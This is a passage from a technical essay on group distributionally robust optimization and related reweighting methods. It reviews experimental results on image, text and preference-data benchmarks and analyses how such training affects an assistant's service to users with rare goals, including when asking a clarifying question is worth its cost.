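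Sagawa and colleagues estimate the losses from a few sampled examples at each step, so their method adds less than 5% to ordinary training time. They prove that when every loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with a single valley), the gap between the method's worst-group loss and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the evidence that the method works for them is experimental.

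The number of samples needed also grows with the number of groups, $K$. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Flexible Sample Queries* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives a near-optimal bound on the samples needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, which grows as $K \log K / \varepsilon^2$. Going from four groups to a million multiplies that bound by about 2.5 million. An assistant could easily have a million possible goals, far more than the number of groups a bird classifier needs.

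With convex losses, the right fixed weights can give the same result as group DRO, but Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample for the non-convex case. In a simplified version, a developer can choose among three models for two groups. One has losses of 0 and 1, another has losses of 1 and 0, and a compromise has 0.6 for both. Whatever the fixed weights are, one of the first two models has a weighted loss of 0.5 or less, which is lower than the compromise's 0.6. But the compromise is the best model by group DRO's objective because it has the lowest worst-group loss.

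### The first results

Sagawa and colleagues trained the same image network with both objectives. These are the accuracies on new images, in percent:

| | Average-case training: average | Average-case training: worst group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard settings | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
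| Waterbirds, early stopping | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, standard settings | 94.8 | 41.1 | 94.7 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong L2 penalty | 95.8 | 37.8 | 93.5 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 94.6 | 25.0 | 91.8 | 88.3 |

Under standard settings, both methods fitted nearly every training image, including the rare ones. On CelebA, group DRO made no difference, as the theory of fading weights would suggest. The networks had learned the right answer for each blond man in the training set without learning to recognize blond men in general. On Waterbirds, group DRO still gained 17 points, so the weights had not faded completely there.

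A strong L2 penalty, 1,000 to 10,000 times the standard one, forced the networks to get some training images wrong. Average-case training sacrificed accuracy on the rare group, and training accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds fell to 35.7%. Group DRO kept it at 97.5%. Regularization therefore considerably reduced accuracy on small groups when nothing in the training protected them.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and testing. In the Waterbirds model trained with group DRO and a strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss before picking the worst, where $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. With $C = 2$, the adjustment adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the landbirds on land. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds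 from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points.

They also compared group DRO with balanced sampling after tuning both. On Waterbirds, balanced sampling reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group and group DRO reached 91.4%. On CelebA, the figures were 83.3% and 88.9%. Average-case training reached only 63.7% on Waterbirds and 47.8% on CelebA, so most of the improvement on these two datasets came from giving the groups equal weight. On MultiNLI, however, balanced sampling scored 64.8%, slightly below average-case training at 66.4%, while group DRO scored 77.7%.

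### Simpler rivals

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked how much of this required a special algorithm. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and picked the best by worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set. Besides balanced sampling, they tested *subsampling*, which discards examples from the larger groups until every group is as small as the smallest. They also added CivilComments, a dataset of online comments that a model must sort into toxic and non-toxic. These are their worst-group accuracies, in percent:

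| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case training | 85.5 | 79.7 | 67.6 | 61.3 |
| Balanced sampling | 87.6 | 84.3 | 69.6 | 72.0 |
| Subsampling | 89.1 | 85.6 | 68.9 | 71.8 |
| Group DRO | 87.1 | 86.9 | 78.0 | 69.9 |

On CelebA, group DRO leads average-case training by only 7 points here, down from 41 in the earlier comparison. The wider search for good settings probably explains much of the drop, since it helped average-case training far more than it helped group DRO.

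Subsampling on Waterbirds uses only 224 of the 4,795 images, yet it does at least as well as the other methods and is about seven times faster than group DRO per pass through the data. Its results hardly depend on regularization. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization, subsampling lost 1.5 points on average, compared with 12 for balanced sampling and 10.3 for group DRO. This fits the theory that the effect of weights fades, because discarding an example changes which points the model has to fit, while reweighting leaves them the same.

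Balanced sampling also resembles subsampling if training stops early. In one epoch's worth of balanced draws on CelebA, the model sees each blond man about 29 times but only about 44% of the people without blond hair.

Balancing does much worse than group DRO on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suggest this is because negation words appear in only about 7% of the pairs, so a model has to learn other clues anyway, and subsampling discards more than 95% of the data to remove a fairly mild problem. Group DRO can instead shift the weights just as far as the losses require.

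On Waterbirds, 224 images were enough, which suggests that the networks had already learned a good deal about birds. All the image networks had started from a model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested what the networks had learned from average-case training. Their Waterbirds model scored 73.8% on its worst group. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same model scored 93.7%. Even a model trained without any birds on the "wrong" background went from 38.4% to 94%. Both models could recognize the birds but relied too much on the background.

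They therefore kept the network and replaced only its last layer, which combines the earlier layers' features into an answer. They trained the new layer on a small set of held-out images with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose to 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, close to the original group DRO results of 91.4% and 88.9%. On MultiNLI it reached 74.7%, 3 points below group DRO.

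*Last-layer retraining* can only use features that the network has already learned. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit indicated the correct label in every training image, the network did not learn enough about cars and trucks for a new last layer to tell them apart reliably. For an assistant, this kind of rebalancing might help with a rare goal that it can already serve but tends to overlook, but it would need practice to serve a goal that is hard to carry out.

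### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Hill and colleagues found that last-layer retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, although it had sometimes seemed to work when the two were equally unbalanced. They varied the small groups' size separately in each set, from 5% to 100% of the large groups' size. Perfect balance wasn't always best, since worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI fell as the groups approached equal size.

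Newer methods outperform group DRO on the standard tests. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares many methods under the same setup. Its own method, which regularizes the network's internal representations, had the highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, made the test harder and more realistic by using little data and very strong spurious correlations, which they also left in the validation set. The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which adds altered copies of the training images to break the link between the spurious clue and the answer. Methods like this one, which use explanations of the model's decisions, generally beat group DRO and last-layer retraining. However,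 Delzer and Bender applied group DRO to a model that had already learned the spurious clue, whereas developers normally use it from the start. The validation sets also contained so few rare examples that choosing settings became unreliable for every method.

Delzer and Bender also cite earlier benchmark studies in which average-case training sometimes matched or beat the specialized methods. Group DRO is now a standard baseline that often helps, but a developer can't count on it to beat simple balancing.

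### Conditions behind the results

All of these experiments depended on knowing the groups. Group DRO and balanced sampling need a group label for every training example. Last-layer retraining needs labels only for its small balanced set, but choosing the best settings takes group labels as well. When Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average accuracy instead, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell by 14.9 points, to 65.6% across the four datasets. Average-case training did better than that, at 73.5%, when they had group labels to choose its settings. (Some methods try to do without labels, with mixed success.)

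The group labels don't have to be perfect. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which gave group DRO 64 groups. It still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups, compared with 86.7% when it had the right groups and 37.8% for average-case training.

Correct labels matter more when examples are rare. With inverse-frequency weights, one mislabelled waterbird on land counts as much in the training loss as 62 mislabelled landbirds on land. Group DRO can make this worse, because wrong labels keep a group's loss high and the method gives more weight to groups with high loss. Hill and colleagues note that even Waterbirds, an artificial dataset, contains some incorrect labels.

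Finally, each input in these datasets is supposed to have one right answer. A gull in a forest is a waterbird no matter who asks, and the evidence is in the picture. The classifier therefore doesn't need to know which group an image belongs to, and one model could in principle get every group completely right. An assistant, however, may receive the same words from two people who want different things, so that no single reply is right for both. No model, however large, can fit both examples perfectly, so the weights on them still help determine which person the assistant serves.

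## When the same request can mean a common goal or a rare one

People with a rare goal form a small group in the training data, like the waterbirds on land, so the results on birds and celebrities suggest that giving these people more weight in training would make an assistant serve them better. This conclusion depends on the assumptions that one assistant can serve all the groups well, that it can tell which group a user belongs to, and that a lower worst-group loss means better help. Whether these assumptions hold depends on what makes the goal rare.

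### What the argument assumes

*Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability* (Rothblum and Yona, 2021) studies when a single predictor can do nearly as well on every group as the best predictor for that group alone. This is easy when the groups don't overlap, because a program can find the best predictor for each group and use the input to choose between them. But the paper defines a group as a set of inputs, so the input always determines the group. When two people use the same words for different goals, a program can't tell from those words which goal is meant.

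According to *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (2020), this problem arises when an unrecorded factor affects the answer and varies between groups, as an unstated goal does.

In an assistance game, the assistant isn't told the human's goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a version in which the assistant sees a single human action before it responds. Two goals that lead to the same action therefore get the same response, however the developer weighted them. The human can learn to act differently for different goals, and the paper gives algorithms with which the human and assistant eventually get about 63% of the total reward that the best pair of policies would. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.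 But if there are more goals than distinguishable actions, some goals must share an action, and total reward usually falls least when the rare goals are the ones served poorly.

So extra weight could help with a request like Jess Smith's, which stated her goal. It could also train a model to detect the altered words in a riddle. But it can't reveal whether a person asking about aquarium prices lives in Washington State, and it has no effect if a goal is absent from training.

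A model also has to detect that a request is ambiguous. In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and two other models a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer. When the ranking didn't settle the question, all four models nearly always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, even if that bundle held one item and the other held twenty. Newer models may do better, but an assistant that fills gaps this way won't detect the ambiguity, so it won't ask the user to clarify.

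The assumption about worst-group loss is doubtful for goals that are hard to carry out, because training can concentrate on people whom the assistant can barely help. Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, found an example in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 4 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets none. The agent played three rounds with each of nine kinds of partner, one of which always defected. The highest possible score against that partner is 3. Worst-case training reached it, while training on all partners equally scored 2. But worst-case training focused so heavily on the defector that the agent never learned what to do with a partner who cooperates, and its average score was 7.69, compared with 8.54 for equal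 training. Minimax regret training, which ignores losses that no policy could avoid, averaged 8.23.

Worst-case training did much better in Villin and colleagues' simulated kitchen, where two cooks score 20 points for each soup they deliver. With partners it had not trained with, the agent trained for the worst case averaged 195.7 points, compared with 151.4 for equal training. With the worst of those partners, it scored 66.0, compared with 33.6. These agents had memory, so they could adapt to a partner during the task. The partners also differed in how they cooked, not in what they wanted cooked, so the agent never had to choose which goal to serve.

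### Ninety people who want A and ten who want B

Suppose 100 people ask an agent to buy aquarium tickets. Ninety need the resident ticket (A) and ten need the visitor ticket (B), but the agent can't tell from the request which one a person needs. The right ticket scores 1 and the wrong one scores 0. If the agent can ask, asking subtracts 0.1 for the person's time and annoyance.

| What the agent does | People who want A | People who want B | Average |
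|---|---|---|---|
| Always buys A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Flips a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Asks first | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the agent can't ask, average-case training teaches it to always buy A. If it buys A with probability $q$, the average score is $q$ for people who want A and $1 - q$ for people who want B. The smaller of the two is largest at $q = 0.5$, so worst-group training leads to a coin flip. Compared with always buying A, 45 people lose the right ticket and 5 gain it. Minimax regret training leads to the same coin flip, because an agent could score 1 for either group by always buying that group's ticket, so each group's regret is its full shortfall from 1. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) also looks for the best worst-group result among randomized models.

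Reweighting doesn't get round this. Say the people who want B make up a share $w$ of the weighted total. Always buying A then scores $1 - w$ and always buying B scores $w$. Below $w = 0.5$ the agent should always buy A, and above it the agent should always buy B and fail ninety people instead of ten. At exactly 0.5, every mixture of the two scores the same. (Language models usually train with a log loss, which rewards them for matching frequencies. Equal weights would then produce the coin flip if the model samples its answers.)

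Asking is different because it gives the agent new information. *CAPTURE* (2026) makes this point about agents that can't tell whether a user's preferences have changed or someone has tampered with the agent's memory. Its proof that errors are unavoidable applies only to agents that have to decide without asking.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the share of people with the rare goal, up to one half, and let $c$ be the cost of a question. Asking gives everyone $1 - c$. The best guess gives an average of $1 - p$, so for the average

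$$1 - c > 1 - p, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad c < p.$$

For the worst-off group, the best the agent can do without asking is the coin flip, so

$$1 - c > 0.5, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad c < 0.5.$$

In the ticket example, $c$ and $p$ are both 0.1, so asking and always buying A score equally under average-case training. If $c$ were slightly higher, the agent would stop asking and the ten people would again get nothing. Under the worst-group objective, it would keep asking until $c$ reached half the value of the ticket.

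The average-case rule is a standard result in decision theory. *Value of Information* (2026) applies it to language-model agents. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that an answer has no value if it changes neither the agent's beliefs nor its choices. Here the answer raises the average from $1 - p$ to 1, so its value is $p$.

Weighting the groups changes this calculation. When the rare group has a weighted share $w$, the best guess scores the larger of $w$ and $1 - w$, and asking is better if $c$ is less than the smaller of them. Raising $w$ from 0.1 to 0.5 therefore makes asking worthwhile for values of $c$ up to five times as large. More weight on the rare group doesn't reveal which goal the user has, but it can make the assistant more willing to ask. It can also make hedging worthwhile, such as quoting both prices to someone who only wanted to know the cost. This works only if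 the assistant can ask or hedge during training. If every training task requires an immediate purchase, worst-group training can teach the assistant only the coin flip.

The worst-group rule can also make an agent ask too often, because it doesn't depend on $p$. An agent following it would ask a million people a question that lowers each person's payoff by 0.4, even if only one of them wanted something else. People's answers may also be unreliable. If 5% of people answer wrongly because they misread the question, asking in the ticket example yields 0.85, and average-case training again produces an agent that always buys A.

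### When the request contains a clue

Real requests are usually clearer than the one in the ticket example, because the agent can draw on the user's wording, saved addresses, past orders and the time of the request. One could therefore object that the example proves little, since two goals almost never look identical.

To see how much this matters, add a clue that points to the right ticket with probability $a$, whichever ticket the person needs. It correctly points to B for a share $0.1a$ of all people and wrongly points to B for a share $0.9(1 - a)$. When the clue points to B, buying B is the better bet only if

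$$0.1a > 0.9(1 - a), \qquad \text{which means} \qquad a > 0.9.$$

Below that accuracy, an agent that can't ask gets the best average by ignoring the clue, while worst-group training makes it follow the clue and gives everyone $a$. Above it, both objectives lead to the same policy. The table also shows results for an agent that may ask after seeing the clue, with a penalty of 0.1 for asking.

| Accuracy of the clue | Score on B, average-case, no questions | Score on both goals, worst-group, no questions | Score on B, average-case, may ask | Score on both goals, worst-group, may ask |
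|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Worst-group training carries over best when the clue is informative but an agent trained for the average case ignores it. When the clue is right 80% of the time and the agent asks no questions, worst-group training raises the success rate for people who want B from 0 to 0.80, but lowers the average from 0.90 to 0.80.

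A weak clue is more useful for deciding whom to ask. An 80% clue points to B for 8 of the ten people who want B and for 18 of the ninety who want A. Buying B for all 26 would be a mistake, but asking them costs 2.6 in total and gets 8 more people the right ticket. The average rises to 0.954, so the developer doesn't need a worst-group objective to justify these questions. (At 95%, people who want B do slightly worse when the agent may ask. It questions everyone who seems to want B in order to protect the few who actually want A.)

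The objection is therefore right about strong clues, but the rarer the goal, the stronger the clue must be. For a goal with a 1% share, an agent that can't ask needs a clue that is more than 99% accurate to remove the conflict. A clue that is 80% accurate doesn't justify even a question with a penalty of 0.1, because only about 4% of the people it singles out have the rare goal.

### Labels, histories and reversible steps

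A developer can add information by putting a group label in the assistant's input. In *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships*, Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues (2019) prove that a policy that can't adapt to the user can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy for that user. One of their remedies is a neural network that receives the user's type along with the current state, so it can learn different behavior for each type. If the ticket agent's input included a label for residents, the two groups would have different inputs, as in the bird photographs, and giving the ten visitors extra weight would help the agent learn to serve them.

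But someone has to supply the label, and it describes the person rather than the task. A resident, for example, may be buying tickets for friends from abroad.

Ghosh and colleagues have their agents estimate the user's type from what the user does, so the user doesn't need to state it. They prove that the loss from using the estimate shrinks as the estimate approaches the true type, provided that users of similar types want and do similar things. Estimating from past behavior takes no extra effort from the user and improves with use, but it helps little when the user is new or acting out of character.

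When an action is easy to undo, the assistant can start before it knows the goal. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) recommends that an uncertain program do less but do it correctly. Horvitz's scheduling assistant, LookOut, read emails and opened the user's calendar at the date the sender seemed to mean. If it couldn't identify the day, it showed the whole week. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) similarly suggests that an agent unsure of its reward start on a promising plan, but pause and seek more information before any action that would close off other options. The ticket agent could put a resident ticket in the basket and show it to the user before paying.

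Suppose that correcting a wrong first step lowers a person's payoff by $r$. Starting with A gives an average of $1 - pr$, so asking first is better for the average only if $c < pr$. Choosing the first step by coin flip gives each group $1 - r/2$, so asking is better for the worst-off group if $c < r/2$. If $r = 0.3$ in the ticket example, starting with A gives 1 to people who want A, 0.7 to people who want B and 0.97 on average. That average is higher than asking gives, and people who want B do far better than with a coin flip over a final purchase. But they have to make all the corrections, so asking is still better under the worst-group objective. The same formulas cover harmful mistakes, for which $r$ is above 1. If buying the wrong ticket did three times as much harm as buying the right one did good, $r$ would be 4, and asking would be better even for the average if it lowered the payoff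 by less than 0.4.

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant that makes this comparison before each turn. In tests, it asked fewer questions when simulated users could correct its answers. But real users can correct a mistake only if they notice it. If only half of the people who want B check the basket, their average score falls from 0.7 to 0.35. This is a serious weakness because users in the WildChat conversations often gave no sign that the AI had failed them.

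A correct label, when one exists, is the most effective of these remedies because it removes the ambiguity before the assistant acts. Reversible steps are the best fallback for a new user, as long as the assistant shows what it has assumed.

### Help that grows with confidence

An assistant can also vary how much it helps. Researchers have worked this out in detail for *shared autonomy*, in which a person and a program jointly control a device such as a robot arm. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, blend the two sets of commands:

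$$a_t = (1 - \gamma_t)\,h_t + \gamma_t\,w_t,$$

where $h_t$ is the person's command, $w_t$ is the program's, and $\gamma_t$ runs from 0 (the person has full control) to 1 (the program does). Their system, BRACE, updates a probability for each possible goal as the person moves, and a neural network sets $\gamma_t$ from those probabilities and from nearby obstacles. They prove, under certain assumptions, that the best $\gamma_t$ falls as the belief becomes more uncertain and rises as obstacles leave less room for error.

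Twelve people tested BRACE by steering a cursor to a target. The level of help averaged 0.28 at the start of a trial, when the target was least clear, and rose to 0.74 as the system became more confident. People reached the target in 98.3% of trials with BRACE, 86.8% when they set the level of help themselves, and 72.1% without help. This is good evidence for cautious early help in a task where each trial lasts seconds and every movement reveals something about the goal, but a person who sends an agent one sentence and gives no further input reveals much less.

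The theory also leaves out the case that matters most for rare goals, in which the assistant starts out confident in the wrong goal. BRACE starts each trial with equal belief in every target, and the proof assumes that belief concentrates on the true goal as uncertainty falls. In the ticket example, an assistant with an accurate prior starts 90% confident in A. The entropy of its belief is only 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split, so a rule based on uncertainty would let it help a great deal toward A from the start, even when the person wants B.

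If each of this person's actions is three times as likely under B as under A, the odds for A fall from 9 to 1 to only 3 to 1 after one action, and are even after two. Over those two actions, the assistant becomes less certain even though its beliefs are becoming more accurate. After four actions it is as confident in B as it originally was in A, but by then it may have bought the ticket. Low uncertainty is therefore a poor reason to take an irreversible step when it comes only from knowing what most people want.

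It helps if the person can see which goal the assistant has inferred. Standard shared autonomy silently steers towards the most likely goal. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) instead has the robot move in a way that reveals the goal it has inferred, which could let a person with an unusual goal correct the robot early. BRACE's interface highlighted the target it had inferred, so some of its success may be due to the display. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) notes that such systems usually work from a short list of plausible goals. Someone whose goal isn't on the list has to override the help, even if they can see which goal the system has inferred.

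## Worst-group training on human preference data

A label identifying residents would let the ticket agent serve residents and visitors equally well. *Group-robust DPO*, a method from Ramesh and colleagues, uses such labels. It adds the user's group to every prompt and applies group DRO to direct preference optimization (DPO), so that training concentrates on the group whose preferences the model currently fits worst.

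### How group-robust DPO works

Suppose the preference data come from $K$ groups, and $\mathcal{D}_g$ holds the comparisons from group $g$. The developer joins the group's label to each prompt $x$, which gives a longer prompt $x_g$. The label can be a number or a phrase such as "people in Nigeria". The same question can then appear in several groups with different preferred answers, and the model treats these as different prompts. The objective is

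$$\min_\pi \max_g \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi; \mathcal{D}_g) \;=\; \min_\pi \max_\alpha \sum_{g=1}^{K} \alpha_g\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi; \mathcal{D}_g),$$

where the $\alpha_g$ are group weights, as in group DRO. Training again alternates between the weights and the policy. With $N_g$ comparisons from group $g$ and $N$ in total, each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a group with probability $N_g/N$, and draw one comparison from it.
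2. Compute the DPO loss $\ell$ on that comparison, multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_\alpha \ell N/N_g)$, and rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1.
3. Move the policy's parameters in the direction that lowers $\ell$, by a step proportional to $\alpha_g N/N_g$.

The factor $N/N_g$ corrects for group size. A group with a tenth of the data comes up once in ten steps on average, but its loss is then multiplied by ten. Over many steps, a small group therefore has as much influence as a large one with the same weight and losses.

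Ordinary DPO already emphasizes some comparisons over others. The size of its step depends on $\sigma\big(r(x_g, y_l) - r(x_g, y_w)\big)$, where $r$ is the reward implied by the policy. A comparison the model ranks wrongly by a reward difference of 2 gets a factor of 0.88, and one it ranks correctly by the same difference gets 0.12. Group-robust DPO multiplies this factor by $\alpha_g$, which grows with the losses the whole group has accumulated since training began.

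A drawback of the size correction is that it makes the steps for very small groups rare and large. Ramesh and colleagues also analyze a version that draws every group equally often and needs no correction. In their error bounds, the number of steps required grows with $N/N_g$ for the smallest group in the first version and with $K$ in the second. If one of two groups has 1% of the data, these factors are 100 and 2. They still chose the first version as more numerically stable, whereas An, Ying and Zhu had found resampling more stable than reweighting. The smallest group in their experiments had 12% of the data, so the correction never went much above 8, and their choice may not suit a group with 1%.

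The method provably approaches the best possible worst-group loss at the same $1/\sqrt{T}$ rate as ordinary group DRO. The proof again needs a convex loss, which must also be bounded and have a limited slope. These conditions hold for a *log-linear policy*, in which the probability of a response is proportional to $\exp(\theta \cdot \phi(x_g, y))$, with fixed features $\phi$ and adjustable parameters $\theta$. A language model fits this description if the developer trains only its last layer, but the guarantee doesn't cover training the layers beneath it.

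### What the label contributes

Another of their proofs shows how much of the work the label does. Suppose the policy is free to give any response to any prompt, and the developer wants the highest KL-penalized reward for the worst-off group. An optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x_g) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_g)\, \exp\!\big(r(x_g, y)/\beta\big),$$

which is also the optimal policy for the average. The policy chooses its response to each labelled prompt separately, so serving one group well costs the others nothing. Worst-group training can therefore make a difference only when the model falls short of this optimum, for example because it is too small, has too little data or stops training early.

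Without the label, the two objectives lead to different policies. Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two answers, and 90 prefer A while 10 prefer B. Let $m$ be the policy's implied reward for A minus its implied reward for B. The loss is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ for those who prefer A and $\log(1 + e^{m})$ for those who prefer B.

| | Margin for A | Loss, people who prefer A | Loss, people who prefer B | Mean loss |
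|---|---|---|---|---|
| No label, average-case DPO | 2.20 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.33 |
| No label, group-robust DPO | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Label in the prompt, either method | One for each group | Near 0 | Near 0 | Near 0 |

Worst-group training led to a coin flip in the ticket example, but here it leads to a margin of 0, which in DPO means that the policy keeps the reference model's odds between the two answers. If the reference model favored A by 5 to 1, the trained model still does, whereas average-case DPO with $\beta = 1$ would raise those odds to 45 to 1. Worst-group training therefore keeps the odds of B from falling further, but it doesn't give people who prefer B an even chance of getting it.

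### Tests on simulated groups

Ramesh and colleagues first tested the method on two simulated groups with 300 comparisons in total. Each situation offered eight actions, and a formula gave the true reward of each one. They measured the higher of the two groups' losses on new data. They also measured the higher "reward error", or regret, which is how much less true reward a group gets from the policy's action than from the best one, so it comes closer than the loss to measuring how well the policy serves people.

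They compared group-robust DPO with ordinary DPO and with importance weights, the same inverse-frequency reweighting that researchers use for classifiers.

When the groups differed only in size, with 20% and 80% of the data, importance weights did nearly as well as group-robust DPO. In another scenario, the groups were the same size but one was harder to learn from, which happens when the two actions in a comparison have similar rewards. Importance weights had no effect here because equal-sized groups get equal weights, while group-robust DPO lowered both the worst-group loss and the worst-group reward error. When the groups differed in both size and difficulty, group-robust DPO clearly outperformed both other methods. Fixed weights therefore seem to be enough when groups differ only in size, and adaptive weights are useful when some groups are also harder to learn from.

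However, the two groups in these tests assign every action the same reward. Each group's reward is a weighted sum of four features. For the second group, both the features and the weights are in swapped order, so the two swaps cancel. The groups conflict only because the policy has four parameters, and the values that suit one ordering don't suit the other. The conflict is therefore more like what happens when a model is too small to serve everyone than like a disagreement between people.

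One variation comes closer to a rare want. The features are the same for both groups but the weights differ, so the groups value actions differently. The policy sees only the features, so it can't tell which group it is serving. When one group was also harder to learn from, group-robust DPO had the lowest worst-group reward error of any method. This supports using it even without a label when a compromise is available, as it may be with eight actions to choose from but is not with two incompatible tickets.

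The same variation produced a warning. Ramesh and colleagues also built a group-robust version of *identity preference optimization* (IPO), a relative of DPO. DPO keeps rewarding a larger margin whenever one response always wins, so it can become overconfident. IPO instead uses a squared loss that is lowest at a fixed margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

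Group-robust IPO had a lower worst-group loss than ordinary IPO but a higher worst-group reward error. It fitted the neglected group's comparisons better but chose worse actions, so a developer who looked only at the loss would have picked the wrong model.

### Opinions from five countries

For a test with real people's answers, Ramesh and colleagues used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of 2,554 multiple-choice survey questions on subjects such as politics, religion and technology. It records what share of people in each country chose each option. They took five countries as the groups and fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model:

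| Country | Items | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 712 | 28% |
| Nigeria | 572 | 23% |
| Egypt | 570 | 22% |
| India | 376 | 15% |
| China | 309 | 12% |

Each prompt named the country and asked for the best response to the question. The country's most popular option was the preferred answer, and another option, chosen at random, was the rejected one. Over five runs, group-robust IPO had lower worst-group loss, higher worst-group accuracy and a smaller gap between the best and worst groups than ordinary IPO.

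This is the study's best evidence about people wanting different things, because people in different countries give different answers to the same question. But it is a weak test of rarity. The smallest group, China, has 12% of the data, compared with an equal share of 20%, while a rare goal might have 1% or less. The test set was a tenth of the items, or about 31 questions for China, so a single question changes the accuracy for China by about 3 points.

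The difficulty of the groups probably explains more of the result than their size does. Training shifted weight towards the two groups on which the model had done worst from the start. If the groups are numbered in the order in which the study lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan, and Japan supplied the most data. In that case, importance weights would have moved weight away from Japan, even though the model did poorly on it. The experiment didn't include importance weights, so it can't show how much of the gain required adaptive weights.

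Reducing each country to its most popular answer also removes the rarest views. If 45% of a country chose one option and 30% another, the second option appears in the training data only when it is the rejected answer. Group-robust training protects the groups the developer has defined, but not minorities within them.

Because the prompt names the country, the model never has to infer whose opinion to give. The experiment therefore supports using the method when an assistant has a reliable group label and has learned some groups' preferences badly, but it did not test an assistant that must infer the group from the conversation. Ramesh and colleagues say their method has no significant advantage when groups are equally large and difficult. Where the worst-group objective is too severe, they suggest training on a mix of the worst-group and average losses.

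### Protecting prompts and preferences as well

Group-robust DPO assumes that each group's prompts and preferences stay as they were in training. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) drops this assumption and trains against three kinds of change at once.

At the level of single preferences, they suppose that up to a share $\rho$ of the recorded choices could go the other way. The worst-case loss for a comparison with margin $m$ becomes

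$$\log(1 + e^{-m}) + \rho \max(m, 0), \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \quad m = \ln\frac{1 - \rho}{\rho} \quad \text{for } 0 < \rho < \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the best margin is 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence in the preferred response, whereas ordinary DPO would keep pushing towards certainty. At the prompt level, the training program slightly shifts the numbers that represent a prompt inside the network, in the direction that raises the loss most, and trains on the result. At the group level, it adjusts the weights much as group-robust DPO does, but caps the total weight that can move away from the groups' natural shares.

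Jian and Yang built their main test from short social-media posts that express emotions. A language model completed the first few words of a post in eight ways, and a reward model scored each completion for a mixture of 20% anger and 80% fear. The highest-scoring completion became the preferred response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. A clustering program sorted the texts into six groups, which made up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the training data. At test time, all six were equally common. These are the accuracies in percent, averaged over three runs:

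| | Qwen2.5-0.5B: average | Qwen2.5-0.5B: worst group | LLaMA-3.2-1B: average | LLaMA-3.2-1B: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 81.8 | 76.2 | 88.2 | 83.4 |
| Group weights only | 83.0 | 76.8 | 88.6 | 83.4 |
| All three levels (TPO) | 84.6 | 81.7 | 89.1 | 83.5 |

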